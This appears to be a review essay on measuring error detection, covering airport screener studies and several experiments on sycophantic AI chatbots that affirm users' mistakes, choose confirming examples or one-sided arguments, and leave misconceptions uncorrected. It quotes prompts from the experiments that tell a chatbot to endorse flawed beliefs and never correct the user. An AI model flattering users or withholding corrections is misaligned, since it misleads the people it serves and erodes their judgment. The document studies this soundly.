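We can't tell from a rising hit rate alone whether planted images are training screeners or only testing them. Hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because the airport selected better screeners. But screeners may also have learned to recognise the images. Each library held about 1,000 images of roughly 250 items. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, but some may have stayed in use long enough to become familiar.

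Switching the software off would help separate these explanations. If planted images mainly motivate people, detection should drop soon afterwards. If they mainly provide practice, detection should decline slowly, and screeners who had seen the images should also be better at finding items that were never in the library. At some airports, the software stayed off for an extended period because it was incompatible with the TSA's new X-ray machines. Well-run covert tests before and after this period could have shown whether screeners got worse, but GAO describes only the gap in the data.

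Planting threats can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing, which is partly why they want airports to keep running covert tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, so planting is not always the best use of effort.

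### Recurrent training and automated detection

Screeners also practise away from the checkpoint, on software that shows them harder images as their performance improves. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales report that screeners' performance improved with this kind of training. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies as showing that screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection high, and international regulations require it.

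If training has to be repeated, its benefits presumably fade, but improvement during a programme doesn't show how quickly. To measure that, researchers would need to follow screeners who had stopped training, and the regulations mean that few working screeners have stopped.

Some airports now use software that flags possible explosives in cabin bags. Explosives without wires or a detonator are hard to spot even for well-trained screeners, because they often look like harmless organic material. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, summarises a comparison of three such systems. When screeners detected few explosives unaided, a highly reliable system helped them detect more. How often they acted on an alarm depended on how likely a flagged bag was to contain an explosive. CASRA advises airports to give screeners clear instructions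 when that chance is below 50%, presumably because people learn to dismiss alarms that are usually false.

That comparison measures how screeners perform with the aid running. The four-year record can't show how the aid affects their own skill either, because the machines in it had no automated explosives detection and Buser and colleagues excluded data from newer systems the airport was testing.

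### Consequences for testing users of AI assistants

The share of faulty work in a test affects how many errors people catch. The reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.68. If a share p of reports is faulty and the reviewer wants to be right as often as possible, the best criterion, under signal detection theory, is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

| Share of reports that are faulty | Errors caught | Sound reports objected to |
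| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 51% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% | 2% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. Real reviewers would probably shift less than this, because they don't know the exact error rate and may consider a missed error worse than a false alarm. Even so, someone who does well on a test in which half the reports are faulty could miss most of the errors in their ordinary work. If the share of faulty reports differed between tests given before and after months of using an assistant, a tester could mistake the resulting shift for an effect of the assistant. But if a test matches the rate in ordinary work and that rate is 2%, a reviewer has to read 5,000 reports to encounter 100 errors.

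The kinds of error matter as well as the overall rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players weren't professionals, and unfamiliarity with the rarest items may have contributed. Still, a good average can hide very poor detection of particular threats. An analyst who repeatedly sees planted reports with missing customers will learn to look for missing customers, but their higher score won't show whether they would notice revenue counted twice.

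Feedback during a study could also prevent the decline that the study is meant to detect. At the European airport, screeners got feedback on a planted threat about once every 34 bags. If an assistant's users were tested that often and told what they had missed, the researchers would be providing the correction that an affirming assistant fails to give. Withholding the answers until the last test would remove most of this effect, though the tests would still remind users that errors exist.

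## Two experiments in which agreeable chatbots left users' mistakes uncorrected

Someone who brings a mistaken idea to an agreeable chatbot may never find out that it is wrong. In one experiment, students repaired faulty code with a chatbot's help, and in another, adults tried to guess a number rule. Both experiments took minutes rather than months, but they test fairly directly whether affirmation stops people from noticing their own mistakes.

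### An affirming chatbot and a corrective one

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning models to debug. One predicted which people had high incomes, and the other which wines were high quality. The researchers planted four faults in each. In the wine task, for example, one measurement was about a million times larger than another, and students had to put them on a common scale. Each student worked on one model with an affirming chatbot and on the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each model. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which model.

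Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate language model, which knew the planted faults, read each question and listed the student's apparent beliefs and mistakes. The chatbot received this list but not the solutions. The researchers instructed the affirming chatbot to endorse the student's beliefs even if flawed, to suggest fixes that matched them, and never to correct the student or offer an alternative. The other chatbot had no such instructions and tended to correct the mistakes on the list.

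Suppose a student working on the income model asks for help rescaling the data, which makes no difference to that type of model. The affirming chatbot should call this a good idea and supply the code. The corrective chatbot should explain that rescaling won't help and perhaps mention a real fault, which is that high earners are rare in the data.

Before the experiment, Bo and colleagues tested the chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open questions that didn't. A language model compared the answers without being told which chatbot had written them. On the questions with a misconception, it rated the affirming chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the corrective chatbot more accurate 68% of the time (against 23% for the affirming one). On the open questions, it found no significant difference in validation or accuracy. But a human expert who rated answers to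 a small sample of the open questions found the affirming chatbot more validating in 63% of cases and the corrective one in 3%. The chatbots therefore probably differed somewhat in tone even when the student had made no mistake.

The students wrote down their ideas about the faults before they began, and the researchers encouraged them to start from these when questioning the chatbot. In pilot sessions, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots behaved much alike. People who ask more open questions in everyday use would presumably get less affirmation than these students did.

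### Half the possible improvement, or almost none

The researchers scored each repaired model on new data, where 0% was the performance of the original faulty model and 100% was that of a model with all the proposed fixes. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the affirming one, which was not significantly different from zero.

The difference of 44.5 percentage points is significant (p = .003), but its size is uncertain because only 24 people took part. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 72 points. Results also varied widely between students. With the affirming chatbot, the standard deviation was 63 points, so some students must have made their model worse.

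Bo and colleagues measured students' beliefs by having them rate 12 statements about the task, half of them true, before and after they used each chatbot. Ratings ran from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and the researchers scored them in two ways. One score averaged the ratings, counting them as positive when they leaned toward the correct answer and negative when they leaned away, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The other score was the number of statements on which students leaned toward the correct answer.

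Students scored about 22 points lower on the confidence score with the affirming chatbot than with the corrective one, after adjustment for their earlier beliefs and other factors (standard error 6.7). The corrective chatbot improved beliefs that were initially wrong, while the affirming chatbot left them roughly unchanged. Neither significantly changed beliefs that were already correct. The affirming chatbot thus seems to have left misconceptions in place rather than added to them.

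The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = .62), but the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of a correct belief could be anywhere from a tenth as high to four times as high with the affirming chatbot as with the corrective one. The evidence on beliefs is therefore mainly about confidence. Students with the corrective chatbot became more confident in true beliefs and less confident in false ones, but the experiment didn't establish that they ended up with more correct beliefs.

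In the same analysis, affirmation appeared to do less harm to students who used chatbots heavily. For them, the gap in the confidence score was perhaps only four or five points. Heavy users may have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement. But 21 of the 24 students used chatbots at least weekly, so this comparison is between small groups with fairly similar habits.

### Following bad advice without noticing

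The researchers also went through each session step by step and classified how students responded to the chatbot's advice. They counted it as over-reliance when a student followed the chatbot's recommendation and made a conceptually wrong change. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the work with the affirming chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

Students did not trust the affirming chatbot more. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often and asked a similar number of questions containing misconceptions, but the advice they followed differed in quality. One student asked the affirming chatbot a misguided question, got irrelevant code in reply, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

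The over-reliance figures warrant some caution because one of the two people who classified the sessions had designed and run the experiment and knew how the students had behaved. The affirming chatbot also gave students far more bad advice to follow, so a large gap in over-reliance was almost inevitable. The share of bad suggestions that students rejected would be more informative.

Correction didn't always work either. Another student told the corrective chatbot that the income model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data) because it used only six features. The chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because it had disagreed.

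In interviews afterwards, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five noticed a different one, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. Bo and colleagues combine the last two groups when they report that 71% failed to notice the sycophancy. Students also rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

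Participants noticed some of the difference between the chatbots. They rated the corrective one higher for suggesting alternatives and thought they had improved the model more with it. But some attributed the difference to themselves. One thought they had done worse with the affirming chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. If people blame themselves when an affirming assistant fails to help them, they may not learn to distrust it, even after repeated bad results.

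The students had only fifteen minutes with the chatbot and were busy with a hard task. Several said that in everyday use they had caught chatbots changing answers to agree with them, and a few treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign. Regular users might therefore notice more over several months than these students did in one session.

### Was it the affirmation or the worse advice?

The affirming chatbot differed from the other in at least two ways: it endorsed students' mistakes and gave them worse information. Its instruction to match the student's beliefs ruled out mentioning faults the student hadn't thought of. A chatbot that offered no praise but gave equally irrelevant code might have produced equally bad results.

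The researchers checked that the instructions hadn't damaged the underlying model. The two chatbots scored almost the same on general computer science questions (82% and 80% at college level, 95% and 96% at high school level), so the affirming chatbot could have corrected students but didn't. That is arguably what sycophancy is, and an assistant can hardly endorse a wrong diagnosis without being inaccurate about it. But it means the experiment tested affirmation and withheld information together.

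The corrective chatbot also had a list of each student's likely mistakes, drawn up by a model that had seen the answers. Few real assistants have anything like that, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have exaggerated the effect of sycophancy. The experiment had no neutral assistant and no group working alone, so the gap of 44.5 points could come largely from the help given by the well-informed corrective chatbot, with little or no harm from affirmation.

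A third chatbot could separate these explanations by praising the student's idea just as warmly and then pointing out the real fault. If students did well with it, the problem would be the missing information. If they did badly, the praise itself would seem to have stopped them from taking in the correction.

### Guessing a rule from examples

Batista and Griffiths's number experiment partly separates the effects of praise and information, because some of its chatbots differed mainly in which examples they showed. It adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the triple 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind it. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two". The actual rule in this version was only that all three numbers are even.

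The researchers recruited 557 adults online and assigned them to one of five chatbots, all based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They received another triple between rounds, so they saw only two after 2-4-6. In every condition where the researchers specified how to choose triples, the triples fitted the true rule, so the chatbots did not need to give false information.

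| Chatbot | How it chose the next triple | Found the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about triples, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
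| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did worst, though its result is statistically hard to tell apart from the confirming chatbot's. Between the first and last ratings, users' confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 points with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 points with random triples.

The confidence ratings may come closer to measuring error detection than the success rates do. Seven in ten people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule, but their large average drop in confidence suggests most of them realised something was wrong. Most people who saw confirming triples also failed, but the triples gave them no sign of a mistake. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

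Participants' success seems to have depended mostly on whether the examples gave them a reason to doubt their guess. Enthusiastic praise appears to have mattered less. Participants found the rule somewhat more often with the agreeable chatbot than with the default one, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

### The prediction that did not hold up

Before collecting data, Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, in the predicted direction but not significantly different (p = .143). With about 100 people in each group, that is a difference of five or six people. A study would need nearly 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 5.7-point difference, so this result is a weak test of the prediction and doesn't refute it.

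Batista and Griffiths also predicted that the default chatbot would do worse than the disconfirming one. It did (5.9% against 14.1%), but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The more striking difference, between the default chatbot and random triples, is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001), but that comparison was exploratory, and they had not committed to it in advance.

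More people also left the random group before the end. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of that group and 1.8% of the confirming group. People who were stuck may have been the most likely to give up, but dropout can't explain much of the result. Even if a fifth of the random group had dropped out and all of them would have failed, the success rate would still have been about 24%, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

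One likely reason random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove people wrong is that a disconfirming triple can refute a specific guess without refuting a broader mistake. If someone guesses "even numbers going up by two", the triple 2-8-14 refutes that guess but still suggests that the numbers have to increase. A random triple such as 14-6-10 would rule out both ideas. If this explanation is right, an assistant that objects only to what its user said may leave a broader mistake uncorrected.

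Batista and Griffiths argue that default chatbots behave like ones told to confirm the user's guess, since the two had equivalent effects. But they defined equivalence loosely, allowing the success rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's success rate. Similar results could also have different causes. Counting how often the default chatbot's triples fitted the participant's guess would be a better test.

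### Ten to one on the wrong rule

Here is a numerical example of the earlier formal argument, in which an agreeable source makes people more certain but no more correct. Suppose 100 triples fit the true rule and ten of them also fit the user's narrower guess. The user considers only these two rules, thinks they are equally likely, and assumes each new triple comes at random from all those that fit whichever rule is true.

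The chatbot shows one of the ten triples that fit the user's guess. That triple would have a one in ten chance of appearing if the guess were right, but a one in 100 chance under the wider rule. Because the triple is ten times as likely if the guess is right, a user following Bayes' rule should multiply the odds on the guess by ten. If the user starts at even odds, they rise to 10 to 1 after one confirming triple and 100 to 1 after two, which makes the user about 99% certain of a false guess.

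A triple drawn at random from the true rule would fall outside those ten cases 90% of the time and immediately refute the guess. The guess would have only a 1% chance of surviving two such triples. The user reasons the same way in both situations, and only the triples they see differ.

The same numbers show why users as a group learn nothing from an agreeable chatbot. Suppose half of them state the narrow guess and half state the true rule, and the chatbot gives each user a triple drawn from the rule that user stated.

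| User stated | What the chatbot's triple does | Average belief in the narrow guess afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrow guess | Always fits the guess | 91% |
| The true rule | Refutes the narrow guess 90% of the time, fits it 10% of the time | 9% |

Average belief in the wrong guess across both halves is 50%, the same as before anyone spoke to the chatbot. But users have become surer of what they already believed, whether it was right or wrong. If every user had instead received a triple from the true rule, the average would have dropped to 9%.

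Confidence rose much less in the experiment than this calculation would suggest. Part of the reason must be that people started out fairly confident. Average confidence in the random group fell by 57 points, so it had to start at 57 or higher, which left limited room to rise. People may also treat each example as weaker evidence than an ideal reasoner would.

### If users know the examples are selected

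The argument fails if the user knows that the chatbot always chooses examples to fit the guess. The user would then expect one of the ten confirming triples whichever rule was true. Each triple would have a one in ten chance of appearing in either case, so seeing one wouldn't change the odds that the guess was right. The user would learn nothing from the example but wouldn't be misled by it.

A user who suspects the chatbot of picking triples to please them, but isn't sure, is only partly protected. Suppose they think there is an even chance of it. A particular confirming triple then has a 5.5% chance of appearing under the true rule (half of 10% plus half of 1%), compared with 10% under the narrow guess, so seeing it still raises the odds on the guess by a factor of about 1.8.

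*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a single yes-or-no question. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot replied with a piece of evidence. Some replies were impartial, while the sycophantic ones gave whatever evidence, true or false, best supported the opinion the user had just stated. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users who trusted the chatbot became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This risk was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic.

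Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true statements, which reduced the number of users who became convinced of a falsehood but didn't eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. They also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was from its replies. This also helped, but some still became convinced of the wrong answer.

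The simulations can't show how often real people would be misled, because the simulated users reason perfectly and the researchers chose the settings. They do suggest that neither a warning label nor a ban on false statements would fully solve the problem. Real users may also correct for sycophancy more than the simplest version of the argument assumes. The results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) are consistent with people allowing for a typical amount of it.

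Most of the debugging students, by contrast, had apparently not noticed any sycophancy, so they could not allow for it. Allowing for it is also harder for a user who asks for a review than for one who asks for number triples. A user can fairly easily imagine the triples a chatbot might have shown. But an analyst who is told that a sales comparison is clear and convincing has to imagine the objections a more critical reader would have raised, and anyone who can do that may not need the review.

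### Errors that come back as advice

Wrong information in an assistant's reply can come from the user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk and colleagues had 60 adults with little chatbot experience rank items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. For each situation, participants made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with expert rankings, which they did not show to the chatbot.

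People who began with a better ranking got better advice. Participants' initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that weren't among the experts' top choices. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.48). Final rankings tended to be worse when more of a person's errors reappeared in the advice.

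The chatbot may have picked up these errors from the user, but it might also have made them on its own. Some items look useful but aren't, and GPT-4o might have recommended them for the same reason people did. The researchers could check this by asking the chatbot for a ranking before showing it the participant's, then counting how many of the same errors appeared.

Even if the errors came from the users, the chatbot may not have been flattering them. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a language model may repeat items simply because they are already prominent in the conversation. Either way, the user does not get an independent second opinion.

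Halfway through, all the participants watched a short video about AI that warned them about sycophancy. Then 28 learned general techniques for writing clear prompts, while the other 32 learned techniques for countering sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism, and requesting evidence.

The targeted training made the chatbot less likely to put a participant's wrong item in the same position. Compared with the change in the other group, the odds of this fell by about three quarters (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the training did not significantly reduce the share of errors that carried over or change the accuracy of the final rankings. The chatbot apparently still recommended many of the same wrong items, in a different order.

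This result suggests that a short lesson on prompting may not solve the problem. It isn't strong evidence against the techniques themselves, because the researchers had not yet analysed which ones participants used. Someone who has just ranked the items may find it hard to discuss them without revealing their ranking. Withholding a conclusion from the assistant, as suggested earlier for the analyst, might work better if the software enforced it by collecting the assistant's answer before showing it the user's.

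### No test without the chatbot

In the debugging and number-rule experiments, errors went uncorrected while people used a chatbot. Neither experiment later tested how well people found new errors without a chatbot, so neither can show that anyone became worse at finding errors.

The final quiz in the debugging experiment comes closest to measuring students' own error detection, since it asked for their own judgment after the session. But it reused the earlier statements about the model they had just discussed with the chatbot. A student who still believed that rescaling would help the income model had kept a misconception, but might have been as good as before at spotting faults they understood.

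Half of the students used the affirming chatbot first, so their second task could in principle have revealed a lingering effect. The order of the chatbots made no significant difference to students' beliefs. This is only weak evidence against a lingering effect, because students who started with the affirming chatbot did their second task with the corrective one, which could have made up for any harm.

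The survival study collected unaided judgments after people had used a chatbot, because participants ranked every new situation alone before discussing it. But the researchers used those rankings as baselines for measuring the effect of the discussion. Everyone also talked to the same chatbot, so even a decline in the quality of unaided rankings from the first situation to the last would not show whether affirmation caused it.

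Researchers could easily add another round to the number task. After the chatbot session, participants would try to discover a new rule by proposing their own triples and learning only whether each one fitted. If those who had seen confirming examples proposed fewer triples that could prove them wrong than other participants did, the chatbot would have changed how they look for errors, at least for a few minutes. Researchers would have to test them again later to find out whether the change lasted.

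## An experiment on thirty decisions in which sycophantic advice did not push people to extremes

In the debugging and number-rule experiments, agreeable chatbots left people's mistakes uncorrected. A much larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann was more reassuring. An ordinary chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they were already inclined to do, but people with opposite inclinations still made more similar choices after talking to it than without it.

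### Ten decisions each, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer. In one, participants learned that someone had picked either a Red Bag, with 60% red marbles, or a Blue Bag, with 40%, and that the Blue Bag was twice as likely to be picked. A marble drawn from the bag was red, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the Red Bag, which is 43%. Other decisions depended on taste or values, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund.

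After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice. For the rest, they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In half of these chats, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A prewritten opening message stated the participant's leaning, and participants edited the message 14% of the time.

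Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy mainly by which arguments the chatbot raised. The share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning was 62% without the extra instruction and 77% with it. Their regression implies that the ordinary chatbot raised about 40% of the listed arguments on the participant's side and 26% of those on the other side. They describe the difference as 29 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of the differences for the two possible leanings, each about 14 points.

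### How the choices converged

Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards the stock fund invest an average of $600 in it, and people who lean towards savings invest an average of $400 in it. With a chatbot, the averages are $580 and $420. The gap has narrowed from $200 to $160, which Conlon and Schwardmann call convergence. If the gap had widened, they would call it divergence.

To combine decisions measured in different units, they divide each change by the standard deviation of the choices people made without a chatbot. If that standard deviation is $200 here, the gap has narrowed by 0.2 standard deviations. In general, the change in the gap is the chatbot's effect on people leaning up minus its effect on people leaning down.

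| Compared with no chatbot (in standard deviations) | People leaning up | People leaning down | Change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The gap without a chatbot was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this effect but did not widen the gap compared with having no chatbot (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.10 to 0.04).

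The convergence of 0.22 is probably somewhat inflated. Three of the 30 decisions were yes-or-no choices, and when nearly everyone already chooses the option they lean towards, people can only move closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of those choices, the convergence fell to 0.14. That is still a clear effect, and the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions.

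Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make people's choices diverge, and only 10% expected choices to converge as much as they did. However, the experts answered questions about sycophancy before giving their forecasts, which may have made those forecasts more pessimistic.

### Accuracy improved, but so did confidence

Answers can converge without becoming more accurate. In the marble problem, both groups could converge on 60% and still be wrong. Seven of the 30 decisions had correct answers, and on these the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.22).

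The more sycophantic chatbot may have helped less. It reduced error by 0.10 standard deviations in a simple comparison. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the reduction was only 0.04 and not significant. Sycophancy could easily do damage here. Someone who leans towards the Red Bag needs to hear that the Blue Bag was twice as likely to be picked, but an agreeable chatbot might mention only that red marbles are more common in the Red Bag.

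Both chatbots raised participants' confidence in their answers to these seven problems by about the same amount (0.14 standard deviations with the ordinary one and 0.17 with the more sycophantic one). The gain in accuracy was smaller and less certain with the more sycophantic chatbot.

The more sycophantic chatbot also made people surer of their initial leanings, even though it did not polarise their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how confident they were that the best choice lay on one side of a threshold, and this chatbot pushed the two groups' answers apart by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did not. The added confidence is a worrying sign for error detection, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

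### Expecting flattery and discounting it

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and adjust for it. In their model, a chatbot starts from an honest estimate and shifts it towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect, then averages the result with their own view. If w is the weight the user gives to the advice, β the actual shift, b the shift the user expects, and G the gap without advice, then

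change in the gap = w × [2(β − b) − G]

In the investment example, suppose the chatbot's honest estimate is $500 and users give the advice a weight of 20%.

| Chatbot's shift | Shift users expect | Average investments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| $50 | $50 | $580 and $420 | $160 |
| $50 | $0 | $590 and $410 | $180 |
| $150 | $50 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
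| $200 | $50 | $610 and $390 | $220 |

When users expect the right amount of flattery, it does no harm because they correct for it. If the chatbot tells someone leaning towards stocks to invest $550, for example, they read this as $500. When the chatbot shifts its advice by $100 more than users expect, they correct too little, and the advice leaves the gap between their choices unchanged, much as the more sycophantic chatbot did. A larger unexpected shift makes their choices diverge.

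The model fits the main results, but the convergence doesn't show that people discount flattery. In the third row, users take the advice at face value, and the gap between them still narrows because the chatbot's sycophantic shift is small compared with their initial disagreement.

It would be better evidence if people with more experience of chatbots adjusted more accurately. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more with the ordinary chatbot (0.26 standard deviations, against 0.10 for everyone else), but they also found the chatbots more useful, so they may simply have given the advice more weight. If infrequent users converged less because they failed to discount flattery, then under the model they should have lagged by a similar amount with the more sycophantic chatbot. The difference should nearly vanish if they were giving advice less weight, because advice that leaves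 the gap unchanged does so at any weight. Both groups converged by 0.03 with the more sycophantic chatbot. This favours the explanation that infrequent users gave advice less weight, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they failed to discount flattery.

People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. But people who recognise flattery on a questionnaire may not correct for it when making a decision, and most of the debugging students had not noticed it.

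### Experiments that found harm

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They first tested how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. For general requests for advice, the models affirmed users 48% more than people did, and people affirmed them in 39% of answers. The models also affirmed 51% of users whom Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of statements describing problematic acts such as forging a signature. The headline figure, 49% more often than humans, appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a difference in percentage points.

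They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. After the live chat, those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Neither a more machine-like tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI system significantly reduced the effects.

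The imagined conflicts come fairly close to testing error detection, because outsiders had judged the behaviour to be wrong. In the live chats, nobody established who was right, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, people discussed gun control with an unprompted chatbot, one prompted to validate their views, or one prompted to challenge them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026).

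*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The unprompted chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which fits what Conlon and Schwardmann found for ordinary chatbots.

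### What the affirming chatbot is compared with

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare the affirming chatbot with different things.

| Study | Affirming chatbot | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Gap between choices 0.22 standard deviations narrower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chatbot | No significant change |
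| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Ordinary chatbot | Gap 0.18 standard deviations wider |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes 2.7 points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Told to challenge | Attitudes about 5 points more extreme |
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to affirm | Told to disapprove | About 1 point more "in the right" out of 7 |

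In the gun control experiment, nearly half of the five-point difference between the validating and challenging chatbots came from the challenging one making people more moderate. Comparing only those two chatbots would therefore almost double the estimated harm from validation. Cheng and colleagues compared their affirming chatbot only with a disapproving one, so their results can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism.

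The right comparison depends on the question. A study of whether to use an affirming assistant or work alone needs a group with no AI. But this group misses out on any useful information the assistant provides, and the benefit of that information can hide the harm from the assistant's flattery. Over months, people without AI would also do more of their own checking, so a difference between the groups could reflect lost practice as well as lost correction.

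To isolate the effect of affirmation, researchers need a neutral assistant that gives the same facts as the affirming one, and such an assistant is hard to design. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives, so it may raise objections that the affirming assistant leaves out.

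The choice of facts seems to matter more than praise. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validating and challenging chatbots had different effects on extremity when they supplied facts, but not when they only agreed or disagreed. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. In Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment, the examples mattered more than the enthusiasm.

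### What users preferred

The comparison also affects which chatbot people seem to like. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for advice. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently preferred validating chatbots, which they considered unbiased, to challenging ones, which they considered highly biased. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' longer trial also chose the sycophantic style.

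Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be due to chance.

These results make sense if people dislike criticism but don't much want more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including some released in 2026. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot, and one-sidedness showed no significant trend since 2024. Developers seem to have settled on a moderate level of sycophancy. That is somewhat reassuring about decisions like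 these, but it also means that people who use ordinary chatbots for months will get steady, mild affirmation.

### Better answers with help, unknown ability without it

Participants gave more accurate answers after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but their ability to reason without it could improve, decline or stay the same. Someone might lean towards the Red Bag, talk to the chatbot, and answer 43%. If the chatbot explained why it matters that the Blue Bag was more likely to be picked, they may spot the same mistake in a colleague's reasoning next month. If it only gave them the number, they may have learned nothing. If they come to rely on it for the number, they may stop working such problems out and lose the ability to tell when an answer is wrong.

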